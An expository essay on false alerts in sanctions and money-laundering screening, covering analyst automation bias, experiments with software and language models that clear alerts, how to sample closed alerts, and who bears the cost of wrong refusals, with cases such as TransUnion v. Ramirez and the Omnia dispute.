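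Suppose an analyst records a judgement on each of 100 alerts before seeing the software's verdict, and the verdict differs from the analyst's judgement on 40. The software is right about 30 of these and wrong about 10.

| | Follows the software when it is right (of 30) | Follows the software when it is wrong (of 10) | Correct final decisions (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 27 | 8 | 29 |
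| Remedy A | 26 | 3 | 33 |
| Remedy B | 12 | 3 | 19 |

Both remedies reduce the number of cases in which the analyst wrongly agrees with the score from eight to three, but Remedy B makes the analyst distrust every score, and the final decisions get worse. The two remedies would look equally good in a study that reported only the middle column.

Over-reliance is hard to measure without recording a person's own judgement before they see the score. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with trainee doctors reading breast scans, counts automation bias whenever a trainee's answer matches the AI's wrong suggestion, which includes trainees who would have made the same mistake unaided.

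According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the software's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A note that the customer was born in 1990 and the listed man in 1969 is easy to check because an analyst can compare the two records in seconds. A note that an AIS gap added 30 points to a ship's score gives the analyst nothing to check. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers operators of autonomous ships, finds that explanations improve understanding more reliably than trust. An operator may understand why the software raised an alert without knowing whether the alert is correct.

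*Trusting the Tool* also reports that asking people to decide before they see a recommendation reduces over-reliance, though it does not report how much good advice they then reject. Deciding first doesn't eliminate over-reliance. Everyone in Kahn's experiment did so, and some still switched to wrong answers. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

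An analyst can't be wholly unaware of the score either, since any alert in the queue has already reached the threshold. But a bank can still hide the exact number, the colour and the rank until the analyst has made a first judgement. Recording that judgement would give the bank what it needs to fill in a table like the one above. *Comparing Two Decision Support Modes Using the Cognitive Shadow Online Policy-Capturing System* (Lafond, Labonté and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool with a similar option. It learns how operators usually decide and can either recommend an answer beforehand or react after they decide.

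*From Sea to System* (2025) proposes a survey that would first ask seafarers what they would do, then show them an automated assistant's advice, but it reports no results yet.

General warnings that a tool is unreliable seem to do little to reduce over-reliance. Students in the flight simulator knew that the aid made mistakes, and *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes clinicians who followed wrong AI advice on chest X-rays even though they had been told that the system was unreliable. The imaginary pilots did much better when they had a specific reliability figure for each source at the time they chose between them. However, they had no other tasks and did not have to look for the evidence themselves.

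Such figures also have to be accurate. In Kahn's experiment, some advice was described as coming from a source that had undergone extensive testing, and some from a source still being tested. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often after the first description, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Because the experiment randomised whether the advice was correct, the "tested" source was no more accurate, and the cadets were responding to a label unrelated to accuracy. Kahn and colleagues nevertheless take the cadets' response as a sign that their trust was better calibrated. A "high confidence" label on a vessel score could mislead analysts in the same way if nobody has measured how often such scores are right.

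In Skitka's second experiment, 144 students used the same simulator, alone or in pairs, after one of three kinds of training. The first group learned about two errors, following wrong instructions and missing unannounced events, and how to avoid them. The second group was told only that they must verify every instruction, and the third was told only that they could. The first group followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for the second and 3.84 for the third. None of the training reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed. Skitka's figures cover only these two errors, so they do not show whether the first group also ignored more correct instructions.

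Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect, and neither did adding a second person, which is a poor sign for four-eye review. However, unlike a second reviewer at a bank, the second student also had arithmetic to do and didn't separately approve each decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help the people overseeing them "to remain aware" of automation bias. On Skitka's evidence, awareness may reduce errors of commission, but it will not make people look for problems the software hasn't flagged.

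Mosier, Skitka and Heers found in a simulator study that telling professional pilots they would be accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. When pilots described their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" warning signs that they would have expected but that had not appeared. Banks rely on the same kind of account when they ask analysts to record why they closed or escalated an alert. An honest analyst could list evidence that was never on the screen, so a bank that wants to know what its analysts checked should also log which records they opened.

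## Letting software close alerts

If analysts mostly agree with the software, a bank may question paying them to review every alert. Letting the software close alerts itself would save much of that cost, but if it wrongly closed an alert on a listed customer, that customer would get through without human review.

### Four designs

The simplest design is a rule that closes an alert when a fixed condition holds, for example when the two birth dates are ten years apart or, for a ship, when the IMO numbers differ. All other alerts go to a person. Anyone can read such a rule and predict what it will do, but a date rule cannot close an alert on a payment message that contains no date.

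Machine-learning triage scores each alert with a model trained on past alerts and their outcomes. A bank can use the score to rank the queue, so that analysts still see every alert, or to suppress alerts below a cut-off, so that analysts never see them. Because both uses rely on the same score, a bank can go from ranking to suppression by changing a setting.

A language model can also do the level 1 analyst's job. It reads the customer's record, the list entry and the bank's policy, and outputs "discount" or "escalate". Only escalated alerts reach a person, at level 2.

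Finally, an agent (a language model that carries out several steps by itself, such as searching and reading) can gather the evidence and draft the reason, while a person still makes the decision. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes an agent that searches the web for a customer's name, reads the top ten results, and gives a risk score from 0 to 1 with a written justification. Tested with three language models, it gave average scores of 0.73 to 0.86 to people on OFAC's list and below 0.03 to prolific computer scientists. These are easy cases because web pages about sanctioned people tend to mention the sanctions. The test also did not include innocent people who share a listed person's name.

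In *Co-Investigator AI*, Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025) use AI agents to draft the suspicious activity reports that banks file with the authorities. An investigator then corrects and finishes each draft. The researchers had first asked a language model to write the reports directly from case data, but on complicated cases it invented transactions and contacts, and correcting the drafts took up all the time saved.

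Agents like these still send every case to a person, but they attach a conclusion. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports a month of live use of a system that looks for money mules (people whose accounts criminals use to move money) and writes a narrative for each alert. The system produced 302 alerts a month with a yield of 89%, compared with 211 alerts and a yield of 61% for the older rules. If yield means the share of alerts that analysts confirmed, they confirmed about 269 cases instead of 129. But the analysts used the narratives while reviewing the alerts, so persuasive writing could account for part of the rise.

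### A test on 12,200 synthetic customers

Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, tested language models as level 1 reviewers of sanctions alerts. Turkish banks must keep their main information systems in the country, so Huyut, who works for one, used open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own computers. Huyut pre-registered the test, fixing the hypotheses and pass marks before running any model on the study data.

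The watch list had 7,103 entries for people on the UK and EU lists. Huyut generated 12,200 customers, of whom 1,200 were listed people with their names written as a Turkish bank might record them. Some names were exact, while others were aliases or had Turkish spellings, reordered words or typing errors. Half of these 1,200 had a birth date that agreed with the list, and half had a small discrepancy, such as a swapped day and month. The 11,000 innocent customers included namesakes born at least five years before or after the listed person, "near-name" customers with a listed person's birth date but a different, similar-looking surname, and a general population.

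Screening raised 7,383 alerts. Fuzzy matching produced 5,823 of them, and the rest came from embeddings, which represent each name as a list of numbers so that software can find similar names even in different alphabets. A 291-word policy allowed discounting an alert only on clear evidence, either a birth date that conflicted with every listed one or a genuinely different name. Small date discrepancies, spelling variants and different nationalities did not justify a discount.

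Three models and a simple date rule applied the policy. The rule discounted alerts with conflicting dates and escalated all others. The table covers the alerts from fuzzy matching, which flagged 1,117 of the 1,200 listed people.

| Method | Listed people missed, all cases (of 1,117) | Listed people missed, without wrongly built cases (of 1,097) | Innocent customers sent to level 2, per 1,000 screened |
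|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything | 0 | 0 | 135.5 |
| Date rule | 20 | 0 | 24.4 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 21 | 21 | 16.9 |
| qwen3.8-flash-next | 25 | 24 | 7.0 |
| gemma-4-31b | 17 | 17 | 0.6 |

All three models sent fewer innocent customers to level 2 than the date rule did, but they failed to escalate 1.5% to 2.2% of the listed people. (A stricter rule that escalated only exact date matches missed 49%, because half of the listed customers had a slightly wrong date.)

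A model could pass the safety test without beating the date rule, as long as the results ruled out, with the usual 95% interval, a miss rate more than 2 percentage points higher than the rule's. All three models passed. But the date rule had missed 20 listed customers. It should have missed none, because no listed customer was supposed to have a conflicting date, so Huyut went back to find out why.

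The cause was a bug in the program that altered the birth dates. When changing one digit of the day gave 0 or a number above 28, the program set the day to 18. A listed person born on the 30th could therefore end up with a date 12 days off, which is a conflict under the policy. This affected 21 customers, 20 of whom had an alert. The date rule discounted all 20 alerts, as the policy required, but the test counted them as misses. The models escalated nearly all of them, against the policy, and the test counted those escalations as correct.

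Without those customers, the date rule misses nobody and no model passes. Depending on the model, the miss rate could plausibly be as much as 2.5 to 3.2 percentage points above the rule's. Huyut published this correction next to the original result but did not rebuild the faulty cases or rerun the models on them.

The date rule scored perfectly because of how Huyut built the test, in which no correctly built listed customer had a conflicting date. At a real bank, a false date in a passport or a wrong date on the list would defeat the rule.

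The models' savings also depend on the mix of customers. The date rule cleared 1,355 of the 1,653 innocent customers with alerts. The 298 it escalated all had a similar name and the same birth date as a listed person. A real bank has few such customers. The test also left out payment alerts with no birth date, which are common at a real bank.

At the illustrative costs used earlier, even a 2% miss rate is expensive. The bank in the base-rate example had 19 true alerts, so a model with that rate would miss 0.38 listed customers on average. At £160,000 each, the misses would cost about £61,000, while having analysts review all 2,019 alerts costs about £40,000. The comparison assumes that analysts never miss anyone, which overstates their accuracy. Huyut's test included no human analysts, so it does not show whether the models are worse than analysts.

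### How the models missed listed people

The models made different mistakes. The DeepSeek model treated small date discrepancies as conflicts, although the policy ruled this out, and 20 of its 21 misses involved customers with such a discrepancy. Language models made the same mistake on the OpenSanctions pairs. The Gemma model treated reordered or mistyped names as different names, which caused 11 of its 17 misses. This tendency probably also explains why it sent the fewest innocent customers to level 2.

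The Qwen model's failures are the most worrying for reviewers. In 17 of its 24 misses, it recorded neither a date conflict nor a different name but still discounted the alert. A reviewer who read only the stated reason would find the analysis correct, even though the decision was wrong.

Huyut proposes a combination but has not tested it. A rule would compare the dates, the model would assess only the names, and a simple check would catch decisions that contradict the model's own assessment. In the corrected results, the three models had a total of 62 misses, 30 from dates and 17 from contradictions, so the combination might have prevented up to 47. Gemma made 11 of the remaining 15 and would still miss 1% of listed people. Huyut therefore wants every doubt about a name escalated.

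Fuzzy matching, the step before the models, raised no alert on 83 of the 1,200 listed people, several times as many as any model missed. It found every exact name but only 69% of Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. Adding embeddings raised this to 74%. Embeddings helped more with Turkish versions of Cyrillic names, raising the share found from 90.5% to 96%, because the list often includes the original spelling.

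### Triage, ARIA and evidence checks

Machine-learning triage is older than language models. In *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs*, Eddin, Bono and colleagues (2021) used about half a million transfers that had triggered money-laundering alerts at an unnamed bank. Their model scored accounts by payment history and links to other accounts, including some the bank had already reported. It removed 80% of the false alerts and kept over 90% of the true ones.

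Suppose a bank has 10,000 alerts and 300 are true, close to the share in that study. Software with this performance would suppress 7,760 false alerts and up to 30 true ones, leaving about 2,200 to review. A bank might accept that for money laundering, but missing up to one true alert in ten would be hard to defend under strict liability for sanctions violations. In the study, "true" meant only that the bank had filed a suspicious activity report, not that anyone had proved laundering.

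*Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a task much closer to sanctions screening. Its system, ARIA, helps TikTok's payment service decide whether a new user is the person on a watchlist. ARIA makes a first decision, answers a set of questions about its evidence and assumptions, and rates its own confidence. If the rating is moderate or low, it can send a question to a compliance expert, and it stores the answer as a dated rule that replaces any older rule it contradicts. Experts therefore don't review the mistakes ARIA makes with high confidence.

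The test used 11,846 real cases, of which 156 were matches. With up to 1,000 questions, ARIA recognised 89% of the matches and cleared 80% of the rest. With no limit on questions, it used 3,121, and those figures rose to 94% and 88%. It still missed nine matches and wrongly matched about 1,390 innocent users. A match usually stops someone from opening an account, so a firm would need a person to check ARIA's matches too.

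He and colleagues score human experts at 100% on both measures, presumably because they used the experts' decisions as the right answers. If so, ARIA's score drops whenever it correctly disagrees with an expert, and any mistake that ARIA and the expert both make counts as correct.

Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, focus on whether a reviewer can check the system's reasons. The system gives a language model numbered items of evidence and requires it to cite an item for each claim. Software then checks that the cited items exist and that the amounts and dates match them. Another check removes a key piece of evidence to see whether the recommendation changes as it should.

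On synthetic money-laundering alerts, 98% of the system's citations pointed to real items, compared with 62% for a language model used without this evidence. The system escalated 75% of suspicious alerts, slightly fewer than a simple threshold rule (78%), though some of the other 25% may have gone into a middle category for monitoring. It escalated fewer false alerts than the rule did, with 53% of its escalations correct compared with 18% of the rule's. Citing real items clearly didn't prevent the system from making wrong decisions.

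| Study | Data | How errors were judged | Who could verify the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huyut | Synthetic customers, public sanctions lists | Misses and false escalations, against known identities | Anyone, because the code, customers and model outputs are public |
| Eddin and colleagues | Real alerts from an unnamed bank | Misses and false alerts, against the bank's own reports | Only people with access to the bank's data |
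| He and colleagues | Real cases from TikTok's payment service | Misses and false matches, apparently against staff decisions | Only people with access to the cases, although the code is public |
| Torres and colleagues | Synthetic laundering data | Misses and false escalations, against synthetic labels | Outsiders could get the data, but the language models are not named |

### Learning from past closures

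A bank that trains its own model will probably use its analysts' past decisions, since it has thousands of them. Suppose the analysts in the base-rate example caught 14 of the 19 listed customers and wrongly closed the other five alerts. If models are scored against those decisions, one that copied them all would score 100% despite missing the same five people, while a better model that escalated all 19 would appear to have raised five false alerts.

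The problem gets worse once the model is running, because nobody investigates the alerts it closes. Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, simulated a similar case, in which a lender sees repayment outcomes only for the people it lends to. The lender's initial data had no examples of good borrowers from one group, which made up 15% of applicants. The model rejected everyone in that group, and retraining never corrected this because the lender never collected repayment data on them.

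The lender could not see the problem in its own figures. Chien and colleagues measured how often the model ranked a random good borrower above a random bad one, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 81% on the data the lender had collected, but 66% on a fair sample of all applicants. For a lender that started with representative data, the figures were 80% and 76%, so the worse model looked slightly better on the lenders' own data. In sanctions screening, the rejected group might be people with a certain kind of respelled name whose alerts the software always closes.

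Wrong labels also accumulate among the cases that software flags. A firm that blocks a suspected fraudster's application never learns whether the suspicion was right, as *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out, and later models are trained on that case as if it were confirmed fraud. Money laundering investigators may report a payment only as a precaution, and according to *AMLgentex* (2025), the bank rarely hears promptly what came of the report and may never hear.

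*Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) states that a bank can train a model on previously flagged customers alone if every kind of guilty customer had some chance of being flagged. Starling's old alerts would not meet this condition, because its software never compared individual customers with most of the sanctions list.

Automatically feeding closures back into the software adds a further risk. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* warns of filters that gradually suppress too much and of blind spots that an attacker can control. For example, someone evading sanctions could make harmless payments under a variant of a listed name until the software learned to ignore that variant.

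### How many closed alerts to check

The review sample has to come from the alerts the software closed, because checking escalated alerts would never uncover one that was wrongly closed. Huyut reaches the same conclusion in discussing an upcoming EU requirement for meaningful human intervention in some automated decisions about customers.

Suppose a bank wants to find out whether as many as one discount in 1,000 is wrong. If *p* is the share of discounts that are wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the bank needs:

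(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or equivalently *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.001, *n* is 2,995. (Dividing 3 by *p* gives nearly the same answer.) Checking that many, at ten minutes and £20 each, would take about 500 hours and cost about £60,000. The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every miss. A reviewer who overlooks 31% of them, like the analyst with a cut-off of 2.5 in the earlier example, would have to check about 4,340.

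If the sample of 2,995 discounts contains no misses, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than one discount in 1,000 is wrong. That rate may still be too high. The bank in the base-rate example would have about 2,000 discounts, so one error in 1,000 would mean missing two customers out of 19, or more than 10%. Every model in Huyut's test missed a smaller share. The bank would also have too few discounts to fill the sample. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of the two misses, it would have to recheck 1,553 of the 2,000, which would use up most of the savings from automation.

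A large bank has plenty of closed alerts to sample, but it needs to detect a much lower rate of misses. If software had closed all 795,712 payment alerts in Starling's review, a sample of 2,995 would have been less than 0.4% of them, but one miss in 1,000 would have meant almost 800 wrongly released payments. To detect a rate of one in 100,000, or about eight misses, the bank would have to check roughly 250,000 alerts.

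Lawyers have a similar problem when they use software to sort documents for a court case and need to know how many relevant ones it discarded. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate the relevant share of the discarded pile to within two percentage points. That margin is 20 times the error rate the bank is looking for, which is one wrong discount in 1,000. At that rate, a sample of the same size would still have a 91% chance of including at least one miss. This fits the view in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) that such samples may reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

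A bank can learn more from the same amount of checking through stratified sampling, which means checking some groups of closed alerts more heavily and then weighting the results to represent the whole. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) used this method to test how well software found a rare topic in text. The method reduced the variation in the estimated share found from 0.034 to 0.014. *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (2017) applies a related method to record matching, using similarity scores to choose which pairs a person should label.

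For sanctions, the bank could check a larger share of closed alerts where the names are close, the dates nearly agree, or the spelling is of a kind the software handles badly. It should still choose some at random, because a sample based on the software's scores may leave out the cases the software misjudges. As with scores, reviewers should make their own judgement before they read the software's reason. Their judgements are worth adding to the training data because they may be the bank's only reliable information about alerts the software closed.

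## How institutions adapt to false alerts, and who bears the cost

Some alerts remain doubtful after review, whether by a person or a program. A payment message may give no birth date, or a ship may belong to a company that publishes nothing about its owners. The firm can then investigate further, go ahead, or refuse the business. Refusing often costs the firm the least, because the customer bears most of the loss.

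### The price of a wrong refusal

Suppose a doubtful payment has a 1% chance of involving a listed party. A breach would cost the bank £160,000, as in the earlier examples, and handling the payment earns it £200. If the bank refuses an innocent customer, the customer loses a £10,000 contract.

| | Bank pays | Bank refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty for the bank | £1,600 | £0 |
| Expected income the bank gives up | £0 | £198 |
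| Expected loss to an innocent customer | £0 | £9,900 |
| **Total** | **£1,600** | **£10,098** |

Refusing saves the bank about £1,400, even though it makes the total cost six times as high. On these figures, the bank gains by refusing whenever the chance of a true match is above about one in 800. If it also had to cover the customer's loss, it would refuse only when that chance was above about one in 17.

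The bank could instead pay £240 for a two-hour investigation. But it earns only £200 from the payment, so it loses less by refusing it without investigating, even if an investigation would certainly resolve the alert. If the payment earned £2,000, investigating would be the cheapest choice. Small customers are therefore more likely than large ones to be refused without a proper review.

These figures are invented, and some misses cost far less than £160,000. Arnold & Porter's *Recent OFAC Enforcement Action Highlights Importance of Real-Time Sanctions Screening* (2022) describes how MidFirst Bank processed 34 payments for two people in the 14 days after OFAC listed them. The bank had misunderstood how often its vendor checked existing customers against new names. OFAC issued a Finding of Violation, which is public but carries no fine. If a miss cost £16,000 on average, the bank in the table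 would let the payment through. But a bank under strict liability can't know in advance whether a mistake will bring a reprimand or a fine in the millions.

Wrong refusals also attract less attention from regulators. The FCA's review gives the average number of days firms took to report a potential breach, but no figure for the lawful shipments they delayed.

### Lists of cleared customers

Firms can cut repeat alerts with the "good guys" lists described earlier, which OFAC calls false hit lists. OFAC's *False Hit Lists Guidance* accepts them as a common and legitimate practice, but warns that they need regular review. An entry can become out of date in several ways:

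- OFAC adds or changes a list entry that resembles a cleared customer. The old clearance should not automatically suppress the new alert.
- The sanctions rules change, for example because OFAC withdraws a licence.
- The customer changes, perhaps by acquiring a new owner, address or line of business.

OFAC's *Enforcement Information for October 21, 2015* (2015), published the same day as this guidance, describes a case that illustrates the second problem. One of Marshall and Ilsley Bank's customers was a carpet company with "Persian" in its name. The name kept setting off alerts, so the bank put the company on its false hit list in May 2009. Importing Iranian carpets was lawful then, under a general licence (a standing permission that anyone may use). OFAC revoked that licence in September 2010, but the bank left the company on the list.

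In February 2011 a company sent a payment for Iranian carpets through Marshall and Ilsley. Another bank later in the payment chain stopped it and asked for details. A Marshall and Ilsley employee found out what the payment was for but did not escalate it, and Marshall and Ilsley then processed five more. The six transfers totaled $67,357. OFAC issued a Finding of Violation to BMO Harris, which had succeeded Marshall and Ilsley through a merger.

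Export Law Blog correctly notes that the company never became a listed party, so it was still a false hit as far as its identity goes. The blog concludes that updating the list had nothing to do with the breach, but "Persian" also suggested a link to Iran, and that link was real. The trade was lawful only because of the licence, so the bank's reason for ignoring the alerts no longer applied once the licence ended. If the entry had recorded that reason, it would have been easy to find at that point.

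The blog's emphasis on the employee's mistake is better supported. According to the blog, the employee did nothing because the company was on the false hit list. OFAC's account doesn't give the employee's reason, but if the blog is right, the list not only suppressed alerts but also led someone who had the facts to disregard them. In *False Hits*, Thompson discusses a second OFAC case, which ended in a $139,500 penalty after a firm failed to review warning signs about a customer.

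### Thresholds, targets and escalation

Firms also adapt by changing how many alerts they generate and how quickly they close them. Suppose a bank has five analysts who can each review 40 alerts a day, but its software generates 260. The manager can hire two more analysts or raise the threshold, the score needed to trigger an alert, until only 200 remain. Raising the threshold is cheaper, but it bases the threshold on the size of the team instead of the harm a missed match could do. It also means that if a government sanctions a thousand people in a week and alerts increase, the bank will raise its threshold just when more of its customers may be under sanctions.

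A bank that keeps its threshold unchanged will build up a backlog instead, so managers often want alerts closed faster. A target of 40 alerts in a seven-hour day allows ten and a half minutes for each. Tracing a payee's ownership through three companies might take an hour, enough time to close five or six easy alerts. Analysts are therefore more likely to meet the target if they fail to notice difficult cases. The analysts in the FCA's review who skipped a mandatory escalation were under this kind of pressure.

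Stock phrases also save time, since an analyst can choose "different date of birth" from a menu in a second. But a supervisor who later samples the file will see the same words whether or not the analyst compared the dates. If the analyst has to enter both dates, the entry takes slightly longer, but the supervisor can check them.

Some firms pay a contractor to do the first review. Its staff may cost less, but they may be unable to see the customer's full records or phone the customer. A contract that pays per closed alert creates the same incentive as a closure target, while the bank remains liable for any missed matches. A bank can also be mistaken about what its supplier does, as MidFirst was, although its vendor supplied screening rather than reviewers.

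Cautious analysts may instead escalate every doubtful alert. Suppose level 1 analysts in the base-rate example escalate 400 of their 2,019 alerts instead of 100. At two hours each, level 2 needs 800 hours instead of 200. Even if both groups include all 19 true matches, the share of escalated alerts that are true falls from 19% to under 5%, so level 2 investigators also face long runs of false alerts. The extra work costs £72,000, which is worth paying if it prevents one additional miss, but not if a level 1 analyst could have cleared all 300 extra cases by asking for a birth date.

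### Refusing whole groups

A bank can avoid many alerts by refusing the kinds of customers that cause them. This is one form of de-risking, a term that has two American definitions, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The definition in US law covers avoiding a customer relationship instead of managing its risk. The Treasury's 2023 De-Risking Strategy uses the word more narrowly, for "wholesale, indiscriminate decisions about broad categories of customers". Refusing one person because of an unresolved alert may count as de-risking under the legal definition, but it does not under the Treasury's.

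US Treasury (2023) consulted more than three dozen organisations, including banks, charities and regulators, and concluded that profitability was the main reason for de-risking. It also named reputational risk, banks' appetite for risk, unclear expectations from regulators, and the burden of complying with rules, including sanctions.

The cost of false alerts is part of what a bank spends on compliance, which affects profitability. For this reason Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* calls the Treasury's explanation, that banks drop unprofitable customers, "arguably circular". It explains little if those customers are unprofitable because of the checks that regulators expect.

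Some of the cost of serving money transmitters, firms that send money abroad for their customers, has nothing to do with alerts. According to Vixio, a regulatory news service, the Treasury found that the cost of checking and monitoring transmitters that serve high-risk countries "often outweighs the revenue generated by these accounts". That cost includes visits to the company's premises, which a bank would have to make even if its screening software never raised a false alert. Mid-sized banks also complained of a lack of staff.

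Determining whether false alerts caused a bank to close an account requires knowing whether the bank would have kept it open without them. The table makes this comparison for two hypothetical money transmitters.

| Per year | Transmitter A | Transmitter B |
|---|---|---|
| Income for the bank | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Visits and document checks | £4,000 | £6,000 |
| 100 false alerts at £20 each | £2,000 | £2,000 |
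| **Profit or loss** | **−£1,000** | **−£3,000** |
| Profit or loss without false alerts | £1,000 | −£1,000 |

Suppose a bank loses money on two accounts, A because of the cost of reviewing false alerts and B for other reasons. If the bank looks only at profit, it closes both, although better screening software would save A. Asked in a survey why it closed them, the bank would answer "profitability" both times. The Treasury's findings therefore show that cost matters, but not how many closures false alerts cause.

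The cause is much clearer in instant payments, where no one has time to review an alert. Nearly all the screening rejections that the European Commission counted were wrong and came directly from false alerts. But a failed payment is much less serious for the customer than a closed account.

In shipping, a blanket refusal might cover all tankers over 15 years old, or every ship that has called at a Black Sea port. If 100 of 1,000 old tankers carry sanctioned oil, refusing them all turns away 900 lawful ships. Some owners of these lawful ships may then buy cover from an obscure insurer because no mainstream insurer will accept them. A lack of mainstream insurance is associated with the shadow fleet, so the first refusal can make a lawful ship look more suspicious to the next firm that screens it.

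### TransUnion v. Ramirez

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, with his wife and father-in-law to buy a car. The dealership ran a credit check, and the report from TransUnion carried an alert that his name matched one in OFAC's database. A salesman told him that Nissan wouldn't sell to him because he was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought the car in her own name. Ramirez consulted a lawyer and cancelled a trip to Mexico.

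Sergio Ramirez was not on the sanctions list, but a dealership refused to sell him a car because TransUnion had flagged him as a possible match. According to the US Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), TransUnion's software compared only first and last names and added an alert if both matched. Checking birth dates as well would probably have cleared most of the people it flagged. TransUnion's current terms forbid customers to refuse someone because of an alert, as the dealership did.

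Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with OFAC alerts in their files. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US law, requires credit agencies to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. A jury found that TransUnion had broken the law and awarded each person $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, over $60 million in total. An appeals court reduced this to about $40 million.

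The Supreme Court then ruled, five to four, that 6,332 of the 8,185 could not sue for damages in federal court because they had not shown a concrete harm. TransUnion had sent reports on the other 1,853 to potential creditors during the seven months the case covered. The Court compared their harm to defamation, which requires that someone else receive the false statement. The 6,332 had the same kind of alert, but it had stayed in TransUnion's files. The Court likened this to writing a defamatory letter and leaving it in a desk drawer, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2021) recounts.

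At the appeals court's rate of about $4,921 each, damages for the 1,853 would total roughly $9 million instead of $40 million. Justice Thomas and three colleagues dissented. According to SCOTUSblog, they objected that Congress had decided that such conduct deserved redress.

TransUnion also argued that its alerts were not false, since they described people only as "potential" matches. The Court rejected this defence. In the alert on Ramirez's report, TransUnion had not even used the word "potential", and stated that his name matched one in the database.

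The ruling was about who could sue, so it did not decide whether matching on names alone was reasonable. The Act's accuracy rule applies to agencies that supply reports on consumers, so if the dealership had used its own software to compare Ramirez's name with the list, he would still have lost the sale but would have had no such claim against TransUnion.

### The *Omnia*, and why few ship disputes become public

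Kuvera, the coal trader that JPMorgan refused to pay over the *Omnia*, had a contract it could sue on, and it won. The amounts in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Kuvera Resources Pte Ltd v JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A.* (2023) show who paid for the refusal.

JPMorgan had charged a confirmation fee of US$8,894 and promised to pay US$2.42 million against the right documents. Kuvera presented them, but the bank refused to pay. Kuvera then had to negotiate with the coal's buyer, from what the court called a position of vulnerability, and accepted US$2.2 million. Nearly four years after the refusal, the court awarded Kuvera US$98,787, about 4% of what the bank had promised to pay, plus S$11,429 for travel. Legal costs would add to that, and the bank would have owed far more if the buyer had not paid, but refusing still turned out to be fairly cheap for JPMorgan even though it lost.

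Kuvera had not known which ship would carry the coal when JPMorgan confirmed the letters of credit. The bank's review in August 2019 had found that the available sources no longer clearly showed who owned the *Omnia*. The bank kept the ship on its internal list anyway, as a "risk-based decision". The court objected that this in effect required Kuvera to prove that the ship was no longer Syrian-owned. It also found that missing ownership information does not prove concealment, because ownership is often undisclosed for ships registered in places such as Barbados.

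After Kuvera sued, JPMorgan asked OFAC to confirm in writing that the bank had been right to refuse payment. OFAC replied that paying would have led to an apparent violation. OFAC's letter cited the bank's own research as its evidence that the ship was Syrian-owned, although the bank had told OFAC that the research was inconclusive. A second firm that read only OFAC's letter might mistake it for independent confirmation.

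The *Omnia* dispute was about ownership. Disputes over AIS data are probably less likely to become public. An insurer or charterer that turns a ship away before signing anything breaches no contract and may not explain its decision, so the owner may never learn that a tracking provider recorded a suspicious gap. Where there is a contract, shipping disputes often go to private arbitration, and a shipowner may prefer a quiet settlement to a public argument about whether its tanker visited Iran.

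Removal from a sanctions list is also not evidence that the tracking data behind the listing was wrong, because a government may remove a ship that has a new owner or has changed its trade. The number of lawful ships that firms have refused because of jamming or poor reception is therefore unknown, and the small number of public cases is no reason to think it is low.

### The case for caution

Refusing doubtful business makes sanctions evasion slower or more expensive, because evaders need banks, insurers and buyers. The harm from a breach can also be much greater than the fine. If a breach in the first example would do £1.6 million of damage by paying for weapons, refusing the payment is justified when the probability of a breach is above about 0.6%, even counting the innocent customer's loss in full. The bank in the table would then have been right to refuse, although it did so for its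 own reasons.

A firm also sees only part of the evidence. JPMorgan had some papers about one cargo and could not question the *Omnia*'s owner under oath. Its suspicions had some basis, since a lower court had found them sufficient to prove Syrian ownership. In the carpet case, the bank that stopped the first payment knew less about the company than Marshall and Ilsley did, but it asked the right question. That favours holding a payment and asking about it, which harms an innocent customer much less than refusing it.

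Deterrence also depends on evaders being refused more often than lawful traders. In the earlier example of 10,000 voyages, AIS gaps appeared on 80% of evasive voyages and 15% of lawful ones. If every insurer refused ships with a gap, an owner who gave up evasion would reduce the chance of refusal from 80% to 15%. If jamming raised the share of lawful voyages with gaps to 60%, the owner's chance of refusal would fall only to 60%. The rule would then turn away four times as many lawful voyages, and evaders would have much less to gain by obeying the law.

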